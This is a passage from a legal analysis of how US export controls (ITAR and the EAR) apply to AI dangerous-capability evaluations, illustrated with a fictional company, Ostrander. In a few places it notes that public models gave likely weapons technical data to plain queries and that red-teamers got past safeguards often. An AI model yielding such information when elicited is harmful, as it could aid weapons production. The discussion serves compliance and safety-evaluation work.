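The older court cases do not settle the point either. The ruling in *Edler* depended on how closely the exported data related to munitions. In *The Progressive*, the government argued that public information could become restricted once a writer had synthesised it. But the judge found that the article contained important concepts that were not public, so the ruling does not show how he would have decided a case involving only public facts. The case also arose under the Atomic Energy Act. A lawyer should search for newer decisions before relying on either argument.

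Until an agency rules, Ostrander would be prudent to treat Tran's answer as controlled if the unpublished part helps someone make a listed item. Ostrander can treat the separate articles as public and share them with Gareth Bevan in Bristol. Sending him only the steps that matter, in order, would also give him the selection.

### Answers from public models and confidential benchmarks

Although millions of people can use a public chatbot, each answer goes to one user in reply to one prompt. Khawam and Schnabel point out that this falls short of the broad public distribution both tests require. A reply to one user is also not among the channels ITAR lists for putting information in the public domain.

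A model's answer probably doesn't count as published just because any other user could ask the same question. That user might get a different answer or a refusal, and the EAR's test depends on whether the information "has been made available", which is hard to say of an answer the model has not yet produced. The case for treating evaluation transcripts as published is even weaker, because Ostrander is testing an unreleased model and trying to elicit answers that ordinary users would not get. If the model simply repeats a published article, the information is public because of the article.

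A benchmark shared under a confidentiality agreement does not count as public under either set of rules. Suppose Ostrander sends its question set to Calderbrook and two other firms, which promise not to pass it on. The promise restricts further dissemination, so the set is not published under the EAR. It is not public domain under ITAR either, because members of the public cannot get it through any listed channel. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* also cautions researchers about information that remains under access or proprietary restrictions. However, the agreement does not make a question about an unlisted subject controlled, or change the public status of a fact from a library book.

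Benchmarks on hosting sites can be harder to classify. One that anyone can download after opening a free account resembles a library with a guard at the door, which BIS considers open. If the maintainer gives the benchmark only to approved researchers who agree not to repost the answers, it probably fails the EAR test for published information. BIS does let conference organisers choose attendees by expertise, but those attendees can take their notes home and share them.

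Ostrander could make its own benchmark public by posting it, but whether a first publication of controlled information needs permission is a separate question.

### Records that prove public origin

A team that relies on these exclusions should be able to show where each fact came from. For information that may be listed, a useful record has:

- the source, with the page or passage and the edition
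- the channel through which the public could get it, such as a journal subscription, library catalogue entry or patent number
- a saved copy, with evidence that the source was public before the team shared the material
- any restriction on the source, such as a login, an approval process or a confidentiality agreement
- the name of the person who checked it, and the date

If an answer was assembled from several sources, the record should also show whether any one of them contains the whole procedure, and where each choice or correction came from. An entry of "expert judgement" is useful because it identifies a part that may be unpublished.

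Model output needs a separate check because a model can invent a citation or cite a real source that does not support the claim. Someone cleared to see the output has to open the source and find the passage. If a search turns up nothing, the team should not assume that the information is public just because the model learned from public data.

The team should make these records as it writes the questions. ITAR requires such contemporaneous records for some "specially designed" claims but not for public-domain claims. Even so, records made at the time will probably persuade an official more than a list of sources found after an inquiry begins. ITAR requires exporters who use certain exemptions to keep written certifications for five years. The public-domain exclusion is not an exemption, so that rule does not apply directly, but five years is a sensible minimum for keeping these records.

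The record can be sensitive because a table that links every step of Tran's answer to its source, in order and with the corrections marked, contains the same selection of information as the answer. Ostrander should give it the same access restrictions as the answer key and keep it out of any folder Bevan can open unless he may also see the key.

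## When fundamental research falls outside the rules

Unpublished information can still fall outside export controls if it comes from fundamental research, which is roughly research whose results scientists normally publish and share. The EAR's exclusion can cover work at a company, but ITAR's covers only accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. A company's test can therefore qualify under the EAR but not under ITAR.

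### A Cold War compromise

In the early 1980s US officials tried to keep some unclassified science from potential adversaries. According to Physics Today, the government used export controls and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreign nationals attended. Several professional societies protested. In December 1982 the White House's *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) ordered a review of how to protect sensitive but unclassified research.

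The outcome was National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed on 21 September 1985. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and "product utilization". Six days later, the White House (1985) stated that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the work.

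Physics Today reported a loophole in the directive, which still let agencies review research in progress for possible classification. The directive also allowed restrictions under existing statutes, and both ITAR and the EAR rest on statutes. A researcher therefore can't rely on the directive alone and has to meet the conditions in the regulations. A law-firm article from March 2026, Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, describes the directive as still current but under pressure from officials and members of Congress worried about China.

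### The two current rules

The EAR's rule on fundamental research is section 734.8, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* reproduces with its notes. Technology that arises during fundamental research, or results from it, is not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons".

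This definition does not mention the type of institution, and one of the notes refers expressly to companies. It also omits the directive's contrast between fundamental research and industrial development. That omission helps a company argue that testing its own product can be research.

Under the EAR, research intended for publication qualifies as fundamental research even if no journal accepts it, according to an older answer in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

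ITAR's definition of public domain includes fundamental research as the last of eight channels in section 120.34. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022) limits this channel to basic and applied research in science and engineering at accredited US institutions of higher learning. University research does not qualify if the university or its researchers accept "other restrictions on publication" of the results, or if the US government funds the work and specific controls on access and dissemination apply. DDTC proposed broad ITAR amendments on 1 October 2026, but Legal 500's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026) lists no change to this section.

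Lawyers can read ITAR's rule in two ways when results are still unpublished. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for research administrators, warns that such results may not count as public domain unless the responsible agency has approved their release. This reading follows the section's opening words, which require information that "is published". The other reading is that the fundamental-research channel also covers results on their way to publication. This seems better, because results already in a journal or library would usually qualify through those channels, and the fundamental-research channel would otherwise add very little. Still, a university that relied on this reading to give a foreign student unpublished munitions data would be taking a risk.

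### Reviews before publication

Sponsors often want to see a paper before it appears. The EAR distinguish between reviews by their purpose and by who can stop publication.

| Review | Effect under the EAR |
|---|---|
| Patent check that causes only a temporary delay | Results still qualify |
| Sponsor checks solely for its own confidential information, which it gave the researchers | Results still qualify |
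| Federal agency or federally funded research centre reviews its own scientists' work under an appropriate system | Results still qualify |
| Researchers volunteer for US government review | Results qualify when the researchers release them in line with the review |
| Government sponsor can withhold permission to publish | Results do not qualify until the researchers have satisfied all such controls and are free to publish |

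A safety review is not one of the three kinds of review that leave the exclusion intact. If an AI developer funds a university study and reserves the right to remove dangerous answers, the researchers are not free to publish those answers, even though the developer has good reasons for removing them.

ITAR has no comparable list. A sponsor's brief check for its own confidential information may be harmless in practice, but ITAR does not expressly permit it. A university whose test involves anything on the Munitions List should settle the wording of the review clause before signing.

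### What researchers bring into the project

The exclusion covers the results of the research, but not controlled information that someone supplies for the researchers to use. The University of Hawaii calls these "output data" and "input data", and warns that a foreign student may be free to see the results but not the sponsor's information.

If a company gives a university group its unpublished process for making a listed toxin so that the group can write realistic questions, the process stays controlled. Any part of it that the group repeats in the answer key also stays controlled, even though the group wrote the key during its research. Information from an open journal does not raise this problem because it already counts as published.

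A model's answers are easier to treat as research output because the model generates them during the test. The exception would be a model that repeats controlled information from its developer's private training data. The fundamental research exclusion covers only information, according to the University of Akron's *Fundamental Research*, so a pathogen sample or a listed piece of equipment remains controlled.

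### A university benchmark and a company test

In a hypothetical case, biologists at an accredited university in Ohio write 300 questions, put them to several public models and plan to publish the questions, answers and transcripts in full. Nobody else has a say in publication.

Their results are outside the EAR from the first draft, so they can share a draft answer with a foreign student in the next office or a colleague in Kyoto before the paper is published. Under the better reading of ITAR, the results should also qualify as fundamental research. Work that the Kyoto colleague does in Japan would not qualify under ITAR, because it takes place outside an accredited US institution.

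The group could lose this position by signing an access agreement. If it accepts an unreleased model in return for letting the developer approve the paper, it has accepted a restriction that probably serves the developer's proprietary interests. A narrower agreement would let the developer remove only its own confidential details. The EAR allow that for a "sponsor of research", but section 734.8 does not specify whether supplying a model but no money makes a developer a sponsor.

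Ostrander, the fictional company in San Francisco, cannot use ITAR's fundamental research exclusion because it is not an accredited institution of higher learning. Neither is Calderbrook, its contractor in Bristol. Hiring a professor to advise on the questions would not change that. If Ostrander instead paid a US university to run a separate test and left it free to publish, the university's results might qualify.

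Under the EAR, Ostrander can at least argue that some of its work is fundamental research. It plans to publish its scores and a few sample questions, so technology in those questions could qualify if its researchers are free to publish it. Ostrander will keep the answer key and most of the transcripts confidential. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's notes to section 734.8, once a company decides to keep technology in its results "restricted or proprietary", that technology becomes subject to the EAR if it is of a kind the EAR control. An ordinary employment contract that lets Ostrander stop its scientists from publishing has a similar effect.

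Ostrander also has to show that its test is research whose results people ordinarily publish. Developers publish findings about their models' dangerous capabilities, which supports its case. But they rarely publish the full transcripts behind those findings, so the case is weaker for the transcripts, which are the material most likely to be controlled.

### Tests that a government pays for

Suppose a federal agency funds the Ohio group under a contract that lets the agency block publication. The EAR list this as an example of a specific national security control, so the results do not qualify as fundamental research while the restriction lasts. They can qualify once the group has satisfied every control and is free to publish. If the agency approves only the method for publication, the answers remain outside the exclusion.

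ITAR is stricter. Research with specific government controls on access and dissemination is not fundamental research, and the section doesn't say that it becomes fundamental when the controls end. But the group could still publish with the approval of the responsible US agency, because public release with that approval is a separate route into the public domain.

Not every security clause has this effect. Under the EAR, a clause that excludes non-US citizens from the project is a specific control, but a general reminder to obey export control laws, or that the government keeps the right to classify, is not. Berkeley Lab tells its scientists that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted no citizenship limits, and Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that agreeing to a sponsor's limits on foreign nationals can forfeit the exclusion. A university that accepts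 a team of only US citizens as a precaution may therefore need a licence if a foreign colleague later sees the results.

Defense Department funding raises a newer version of this problem. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) explains that Congress has barred the department from funding universities specifically to do fundamental research with academic institutions on a government list, or with their employees. By August 2026 the list had 130 foreign institutions, most of them in China. A grant clause that enforces this ban restricts who may take part in the research, so it resembles the EAR's examples of specific controls. The results could still qualify as fundamental research once the university had met the condition and was free to publish, but the university should get advice on the clause before relying on the exclusion.

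### Withholding the dangerous questions

Benchmark authors face a harder choice when nobody has imposed limits on them. Suppose the Ohio group publishes its method, its scores and 20 sample questions. It withholds the other 280 questions and their answers because some of the answers could help someone make a toxin.

Under the EAR, the withheld part probably loses the exclusion. The note about "restricted or proprietary" technology applies to decisions by researchers and institutions as well as companies, and it has no exception for safety. The method stays outside the EAR because the group still publishes it.

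Losing the exclusion does not make all 280 questions controlled. The answers most likely to need a licence are those with unpublished details peculiar to a listed item, and the group probably withheld the set because of these same answers.

The group might reply that its answers still qualify because section 734.8 treats results as intended for publication "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" them, and nobody else is stopping it from publishing. But a researcher who decides alone to keep something restricted is always free to change their mind. If that freedom were enough, the note on such decisions would have almost no effect.

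The group's decision may also count as an *accepted* restriction, which could affect the rest of the project. Under the EAR's definition, research isn't fundamental if the researchers have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. On a strict reading, one accepted restriction could remove the exclusion from the method the group plans to publish, and from every draft, until publication. Other parts of the section suggest a narrower result, because their test is whether the researchers are free to publish the particular technology.

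In ordinary English, accepting a restriction means agreeing to one that someone else proposes, not making a decision of one's own. The EAR's separate note on researchers' own decisions supports this reading, because the note would be largely unnecessary if every such decision counted as accepting a restriction. So the Ohio group has probably not accepted one.

The answer changes if the group has accepted a restriction. A developer might give it access to a model on condition that the model's answers stay secret, or a funder might require the group to follow a policy on hazardous information. The group could argue that safety is neither a proprietary nor a national security reason for the restriction, but keeping toxin instructions from potential attackers sounds very much like national security.

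The risk is greater under ITAR because its phrase "other restrictions on publication" does not limit the reasons for a restriction. If the State Department treated a voluntary decision to withhold answers as an accepted restriction, the whole university project could fail to qualify as fundamental research. The ordinary meaning of "accept" weighs against that reading. Even so, the withheld answers would be hard to describe as information researchers ordinarily publish, and they would not be generally accessible to the public. Neither regulation expressly addresses withholding information for safety.

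The timing of a decision to withhold results also matters. Suppose the group planned to publish everything, showed a draft to an Indian postdoctoral researcher in May and decided in July to withhold the answers. The EAR's note applies "once a decision is made", which suggests that the May disclosure was not an export but that later ones could be. If the group had always meant to keep the answers secret, it never had the required intent to publish them. A dated publication plan would help show when the group decided to withhold them.

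The group can also decide later to publish questions it had withheld. Under the EAR, technology can qualify as fundamental research again once the accepted restrictions on publishing it expire or are removed, and the same reasoning should apply here.

The EAR therefore creates an awkward incentive to publish. The group can send its most dangerous answers to a reviewer in Bristol without an EAR licence if it publishes them, but it may need a licence to have the same reviewer check them if it doesn't.

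### *United States v. Roth*

The best-known prosecution involving university research is that of John Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, an electrically charged gas. He also owned a minority share of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company that his former student Daniel Sherman helped run. Judge Boyce Martin recounted the case for the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011).

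In May 2004 the Air Force hired the company to develop plasma actuators, devices that could control the flight of small military drones. Roth worked as a consultant. The first phase covered design, and the second covered tests in a wind tunnel and on a non-military aircraft. Sherman told Roth that the money came from "6.2" funds, the Defense Department's category for applied research, and Roth understood this to mean that export controls would apply.

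ITAR's definition of fundamental research includes applied research, so the category alone would not have ruled it out. The contract terms were much more damaging. Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was subject to export controls. The contract and subcontract also incorporated federal rules that barred foreign nationals from the project, and the Air Force identified several of the technical reports as controlled.

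Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Sherman objected to Dai, so they planned for Bonds to handle controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. But Dai eventually got access to the company's weekly reports. He also worked with the Force Stand, a device the team had built to test the actuators. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to the device several times.

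When Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace Dai, Sherman objected again. Roth turned to the university for support, telling its export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, that the project was military but that its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data were controlled. Dai left the project, and Witherspoon warned Roth not to take anything from the second phase on an upcoming lecture trip to China.

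Roth flew to China in May 2006 with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports and a laptop. The laptop held a proposal to a Defense Department research agency that contained controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files on the trip, but Roth had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's address. The FBI and Air Force investigators opened a joint inquiry that month, according to Kidwell's *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*.

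In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, 15 counts of exporting defense articles and services without a licence, and wire fraud. He received a four-year prison sentence in July 2009, according to JD Supra. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in January 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

On appeal Roth argued that the data were not defense articles, because his part of the project would end before anyone put an actuator on a military aircraft. The court disagreed, because ITAR's definition covers information for design and development, and the project's final aim was to put the actuators on military drones.

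Roth also argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The court held that the government had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful. Finally, he said he could not have known what was in the proposal because he had never opened the file. The judges thought a jury could infer his knowledge from his discussions with Sherman and the warnings he had received.

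The court did not rule on the fundamental-research exclusion, which was not among Roth's three arguments. Roth worked at a university in a field with published research, but the project's unpublished data was still controlled. Under the current ITAR text, the government's limits on foreign participation would almost certainly have ruled out the exclusion. A university evaluation team that accepts similar terms should expect the same result.

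The court's reasoning about the project's final aim is harder to apply to AI tests, because the Air Force wanted a better drone, whereas the Ohio group wants to know what a model can do and has no plan to build anything. A prosecutor would therefore need another way to show that an answer was technical data, such as matching it to the Munitions List's entries on biological agents.

Under *Roth*, an honest mistake is not a crime either. The trial judge told the jury not to convict if Roth had acted through negligence or accident, or in the good-faith belief that his conduct was lawful. Roth had signed the subcontract, heard Sherman's objections and received a specific warning before he travelled. An evaluator who takes a laptop containing unread transcripts to a conference abroad is in a different position, unless a colleague has already explained that the transcripts contain controlled data.

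## Classifying a question bank, a transcript and a capability finding

The table applies the lists and exclusions to six kinds of material and gives the likely result for each. It assumes the material is unclassified, concerns chemical or biological weapons, and belongs to a company such as Ostrander that has not published it. "Outside" means the material is not controlled information under the regime in question. The confidence ratings estimate how readily another careful reviewer would agree, and no agency has endorsed them.

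| Material | ITAR | EAR | Fact that would change the result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question on general science | Outside | Outside, or EAR99 at most | An unpublished detail peculiar to a listed item | High |
| Expert troubleshooting question with answer key | Outside, unless it concerns a Munitions List agent | Key probably listed if the remedy is peculiar to a listed item; otherwise EAR99 | A journal article that contains the remedy | Medium |
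| Multi-step agent task | Usually outside | Usually outside or EAR99 | A worked solution in the grading guide | Medium |
| Elicitation transcript with a detailed answer | Technical data if it explains how to make a Munitions List agent | Listed if it has unpublished steps peculiar to a listed item | A public source for the whole answer, or a fatal error in it | Low until an expert has read it |
| Aggregate score | Outside | Outside | A government decision to classify it | High |
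| Finding that a model can help with a named step | Usually outside | Usually outside | An account of how the model did it | Fairly high |

### Why detail decides

Both regimes control information because of what a reader could do with it. A score of 62 per cent describes a model and would bring a foreign laboratory no closer to producing a toxin. A yes/no finding contains no instructions either. An attacker might learn from it which model to try, which is a good reason to keep it confidential, but neither regime's definition covers that kind of information.

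ITAR's definition of technical data excludes "basic marketing information on function or purpose", according to eCFR. A manufacturer can therefore tell a foreign visitor what a missile is for. A report that a model answered most questions about missiles contains even less information about how to build one.

However, a passage can be controlled without being a complete lesson. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* describes "build-to-print" technology, which lets "an inherently capable end user" produce something from engineering drawings without further help and without learning the design methods behind it. BIS still treats this as production technology. By the same reasoning, a terse answer key that only a trained microbiologist could follow can be controlled, so Ostrander can't rely on the argument that a novice would fail.

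Explanations can count too. In ITAR, "design methodology" includes the reasons for a design decision and the lessons engineers have learned, and "engineering analysis" includes the methods used to evaluate a military item against its requirements. eCFR's *Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research* says in both definitions that "final analytical results" may be provided. These terms mainly help set the limits of certain exemptions, so they do not settle what technical data is. However, they show that the State Department treats a result as less sensitive than the method that produced it, which supports a similar distinction between Ostrander's scores and its transcripts.

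### Questions and answer keys

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to clear. Some, like those in the public WMDP benchmark, touch on hazardous subjects. But a question on general science rarely contains anything peculiar to a listed item, and ITAR excludes commonly taught principles.

The answer options also need checking. Suppose the correct option is an unpublished number that matters only for growing a listed pathogen. A reader without the key still has four candidate numbers, and a laboratory can try all four. Removing the key would therefore do little to change the question's classification.

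Troubleshooting questions are harder to classify. The question describes an experiment that went wrong, and the answer key gives the cause and the remedy. The definition of "production" published by BIS and in the eCFR includes inspection, testing and quality assurance, so an explanation of why a batch failed can be production information even if it contains no recipe.

Under the EAR, the classification depends on how specific the remedy is. An unpublished way of preventing contamination in any cell culture would be EAR99, while one that works only for a listed pathogen probably falls under 1E001. Safety questions are not exempt either, because 1E351 covers technology for disposing of listed pathogens and chemicals. An unpublished remedy for a failed decontamination run could fall under that entry even though its purpose is to destroy the organism.

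If the problem concerns an agent on the Munitions List, the general remedy might also count as technical data, because ITAR does not limit "required" information to what gives the item its controlled characteristics. The reviewer would then need to rely on an exclusion, such as the one for public information.

The question and the key are worth classifying separately. Gareth Bevan, Calderbrook's British grader, may be allowed to read a short question even if he is not allowed to see its key. But some questions describe the whole procedure up to the point of failure, and these can reveal more than a one-line key.

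### Agent tasks and transcripts

Bloomfield and colleagues describe agent tasks that ask a model to design pathogen sequences and draft matching laboratory protocols. The instructions for such a task usually set a goal and convey little about how to reach it. The grading guide is more likely to be controlled, since it may include a worked solution or list the steps a good answer must contain.

Many of these tasks use a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. This helps keep a task outside the controls when the technique is ordinary laboratory work. It helps less when the technique gives the listed item its controlled characteristic, because under the EAR a technique required for a listed item is still "required" when people also use it on unlisted products. A task about a harmless organism could therefore still contain listed technology, so the reviewer has to ask whether the method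 would also work on the dangerous one.

Under BIS's note on "technology", changing the design of an existing item creates a new item, and the technology for the changed design counts as technology for the new item. If a model starts with an unlisted organism and proposes changes that would produce a listed one, the reviewer should classify the proposal according to the listed organism.

A reviewer can't classify a transcript by its prompt, because the same prompt may produce a refusal in one run and a full protocol in another. The reviewer has to read the answer, identify the item it concerns, look for a public source and judge whether the steps would work. The rating in the table is low because a reviewer can get any of these wrong.

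Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a Canadian researcher at an AI laboratory who designs prompts to elicit a toxin protocol, and suggest that the EAR might control this work. The protocol the model returns may well be controlled. A prompt that merely defeats the model's safeguards seldom would be, because making a toxin in the laboratory does not require it. The exception is a prompt in which an expert has included unpublished know-how to get a better answer.

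### Scores and findings

An aggregate score normally falls outside both regimes, but classification is one of two things that can change that. ITAR's definition of technical data includes classified information relating to defense articles, even if the information wouldn't help anyone make them. If a government partner ran part of the test and classified the result, a single percentage could be technical data.

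The other is to share the score in a form that reveals something about the answers. Someone who already has the transcripts can use a sheet showing which questions the model got right to identify the correct answers. Numerical errors can reveal even more. Suppose a transcript estimates the range of a military radar at 520 kilometres, and a report describes the estimate as 4 per cent too high. A reader with both documents can work out that the true range is 500 kilometres. If that figure is technical data, so is the combination of the two documents. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* raises a similar concern about training datasets, which may be technical data if they reflect the performance specifications of Munitions List systems.

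The classification of a written finding can depend on a few words. "The model gave useful help with step four" shows a specialist where the model is strong, but "The model solved step four by doing it before step three" discloses the solution. Bloomfield and colleagues describe evaluation reports documenting dangerous capabilities as potentially controlled under either regime. That is right for reports that quote transcripts or explain what the model did, but it seems too broad for a bare conclusion, because no one needs the conclusion to produce the item.

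A finding can occasionally disclose something new just by naming a step, if specialists did not know that the step was necessary. Joan Pruitt, who leads Ostrander's test, can avoid this by using the stages already named in public descriptions of weapons programmes.

### Wrong and unverified answers

Models often produce fluent procedures that would fail. Neither regulation mentions accuracy, so the answer has to come from the ordinary definitions.

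Under the EAR, an answer that is entirely wrong is fairly clearly not required technology. In BIS's example, a product is controlled at 400 megahertz, and techniques D and E bring it up to that threshold. Suppose the engineers also use a technique F, which they believe will make the product faster but which has no effect. F isn't required technology, however confident they are, because it isn't responsible for reaching the threshold.

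The classification is less certain under ITAR. Its definition of development covers design research, design concepts and pilot production schemes, and engineers produce many of these before they know what will work. An unproven design for a military item can therefore be technical data, and a serious but flawed proposal from a model might be too. The State Department would still have to argue that the proposal was required for the item, which would be difficult if the proposal could never work.

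Most wrong answers are only partly wrong. If a ten-step procedure has one bad step, the other nine may still be controlled. The reviewer should classify the information that would remain after a competent reader noticed the mistake, particularly if the mistake is easy to spot.

A grader's corrections often matter more to classification than the errors they correct. An answer key that explains why a tempting method fails contains accurate information, and ITAR's reference to "lessons learned" suggests that knowledge of failure can count. A grader's comment can therefore turn a harmless transcript into a controlled one. If Carol Stein, Calderbrook's American grader, writes "step six fails" beside an answer, she reveals a little, but if she adds the figure that would make it work, hers may be the only controlled sentence on the page. It makes sense to keep her corrections in a separate file.

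Answers will usually be unverified, because Ostrander cannot lawfully or sensibly test a weapons procedure by following it. The safest rule is to treat a plausible answer as correct until a qualified reviewer finds a specific error that would defeat the whole procedure, since a general sense that models make things up is not enough. Civil liability doesn't depend on intent, so a company that shared a working procedure, honestly believing it was nonsense, could still face a fine. The review record can note a fatal error at step six, for example, without giving the correction.

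### Answers that a machine wrote

Neither the ITAR definition nor the EAR definition mentions an author. The statute behind the EAR covers information "in tangible or intangible form", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The article discusses whether Commerce now controls the models themselves, which is separate from controlling their output.

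Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security, regard the existing text as already settling that export controls apply regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the material. Their example is a detailed schematic for a missile guidance system, which would pose the same risk in a leaked document or a chat window. The argument is strong because lawmakers can make authorship matter when they want to, as in US copyright law, which protects only works with a human author. Export law has no equivalent rule, and adding one would let a company avoid control by asking a model to rewrite a controlled document.

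Nobody appears to have published a case for reading the definitions the other way. The closest is a constitutional argument in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, where Mark and Scher (2025) accept that the First Amendment may give some protection to model outputs. But they discuss licensing models and classifying AI research, and a constitutional limit on what the government may punish would not change the meaning of "technical data".

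In *Edler*, the Ninth Circuit read "technical data" narrowly, partly to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment, and a court might do the same for an evaluation report. This argument is probably stronger for text written by people. Pruitt's report is plainly her own speech, but a company defending a raw transcript would first have to explain whose speech it was.

Machine authorship can still affect other parts of the analysis. The fundamental research rule depends on an intent to publish, which must come from the researchers because the model has none. Criminal liability requires wilfulness, so an employee who did not know that a transcript contained a controlled answer would have a better defence than one who wrote the answer.

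### The Law Reform Institute's test

The institute's experiment is the best available evidence that this problem arises in practice. Publicly available models from all four US developers answered plain queries with what an ITAR expert judged to be likely technical data, each in at least one Munitions List category.

The queries were plain, which shows that getting such answers does not take a skilled attacker. Khawam and Schnabel think that a determined adversary would extract far more, and cite research in which professional red-teamers got past safeguards more than 70 per cent of the time. Ostrander's testers are trying to get the most out of their model, so if they ask about subjects on the Munitions List, they should expect some of their transcripts to contain technical data.

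The experiment has important limits, several of which Khawam and Schnabel acknowledge. They call it a proof of concept and do not claim to have measured how often models produce controlled information. Because nobody built the items, the expert judged what the text described, without proof that it would work. The institute has also kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a guide to evading ITAR, which is understandable but prevents outsiders from repeating the test or examining the expert's reasoning.

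The result has other limits. A model that was positive in one category may have been negative in all the others, and the article does not give the number of queries. The expert thought the information would likely qualify, which is weaker than a ruling from DDTC. The experiment also covered only ITAR, so it gives no estimate for Commerce's entries on pathogens and toxins. The result is a reason to review transcripts, but an evaluation team can't use it to estimate how many will be controlled.

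### Marking a mixed folder

Ostrander needs a way to apply all this to hundreds of files. A simple scheme has five marks:

- *Hold*: nobody has finished reviewing the item, or the reviewers disagree
- *ITAR*: the item contains technical data
- *EAR-listed*: it contains listed technology, with the entry number
- *EAR99*: it contains unpublished technology that is not on the Commerce list
- *Outside*: it contains no controlled information

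Every new file starts on *Hold*. A file gets the strictest mark that applies to any passage in it, and a copy with that passage removed gets its own review. Anything that might be Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that is secret by law, is handled outside this scheme.

Suppose Ostrander's folder holds 567 items. There are 200 written questions with their keys, of which 120 are multiple-choice and 80 are troubleshooting questions. There are also 12 agent tasks, 350 transcripts, one score sheet and four written findings. After review, the marks might look like this:

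| Material | Outside | EAR99 | EAR-listed | ITAR | Hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 114 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Troubleshooting questions | 31 | 22 | 24 | 0 | 3 | 80 |
| Agent tasks | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Transcripts | 128 | 131 | 67 | 5 | 19 | 350 |
| Scores and findings | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 279 | 165 | 95 | 5 | 23 | 567 |

In this invented example, 123 items, about a fifth of the folder, are EAR-listed, under ITAR or on hold. If Ostrander kept one set of permissions for the whole folder, the access limits on those 123 items would also apply to the other 444. The only finding marked *EAR-listed* has an appendix that quotes a transcript. Pruitt could move the appendix to a separate file and have the rest reviewed again.

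Time is the main practical constraint. Khawam and Schnabel estimate that a determination typically takes an expert hours. At two hours each, 567 items would take one person 1,134 hours, or more than 28 working weeks. Ostrander wants to release its model in six weeks. A first reviewer could instead spend five minutes on each item, which comes to about 47 hours, and send only the doubtful ones to an expert. If that left 150 items, the expert review would take another 300 hours. Two full-time reviewers could finish both stages in a little over four weeks. Both should be US persons who know enough biology or chemistry to recognise an unusual step.

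A language model could give limited help with the first pass. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports promising results from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 when it was given a few example items and a tool for looking up the regulations, although the model sometimes relied on hints in the item descriptions. The paper's examples included an AI chip board and a chipmaking machine, which are easier to identify than a controlled sentence in a long biology transcript. The researchers also argue that the acceptable number of errors is zero and that checking a classification takes a person as much effort as making one. Ostrander could reasonably let a model move a file to a stricter mark but require a person to move it to a looser one.

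The marks record only legal status, so a file marked *Outside* can still be dangerous. A procedure copied from an old journal may be free of export controls but still too dangerous to leave in a shared folder. A second label for hazard would solve this. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a five-tier scale for biological data in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, based on how much the data could help an AI model acquire dangerous capabilities. The lowest tier covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. They designed the scale for training data and describe its categories as preliminary, so Ostrander would have to adapt it, but restricting only a narrow upper range suits evaluation material too.

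A file's mark can go out of date even if the file doesn't change. The agencies may amend their lists, or someone may publish the missing step. BIS can also tell a company, orally or in writing, that a particular transaction needs a licence because of a risk in its end use, even if the items would normally need none (*Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics of AI Export Controls*, CSET, Georgetown University). Ostrander might then need a licence to send an *EAR99* file. Each mark should therefore include the reviewer's name, the date and the edition of the list used.

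## Giving foreign-national staff access to controlled material

Once Ostrander has marked its files, Joan Pruitt has to decide who may open each one. Releasing controlled information to a foreign person is a deemed export, even in the San Francisco office. So she has to work out who on the team is a foreign person, what actions would release a file to them, and which countries would count as the destination.

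### Visa holders and green-card holders

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists students, tourists, scholars and airline crew among the people the deemed-export rules cover. A work visa of any length does not exempt its holder, but people granted asylum are exempt because they are protected persons.

Anh Tran has a green card, so she may read any file that Pruitt may read, unless a government contract limits the project to citizens. Paulo Freitas and Mehdi Karimi are foreign persons because they are on work visas. Calderbrook is also a foreign person, although one of its two graders, Carol Stein, is an American.

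### Is the ability to open a file an export?

The State Department's position was once close to treating a foreign colleague's mere ability to open a file as an export, and staff often hear this rule in export-control training. Steptoe's *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-Export, Retransfer* describes a long-standing policy of treating theoretical access to technical data as an export.

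The policy changed in 2016. In June BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. On the same day the State Department wrote that giving someone physical access to data is not itself an export, but that an export occurs if the person then views it. In *Export Control Reform Offers Revisions to Key Terms*, Akin Gump pointed out a tension between the two agencies' positions and asked for clarification. In September the State Department confirmed that potential access is not a release but actual access is.

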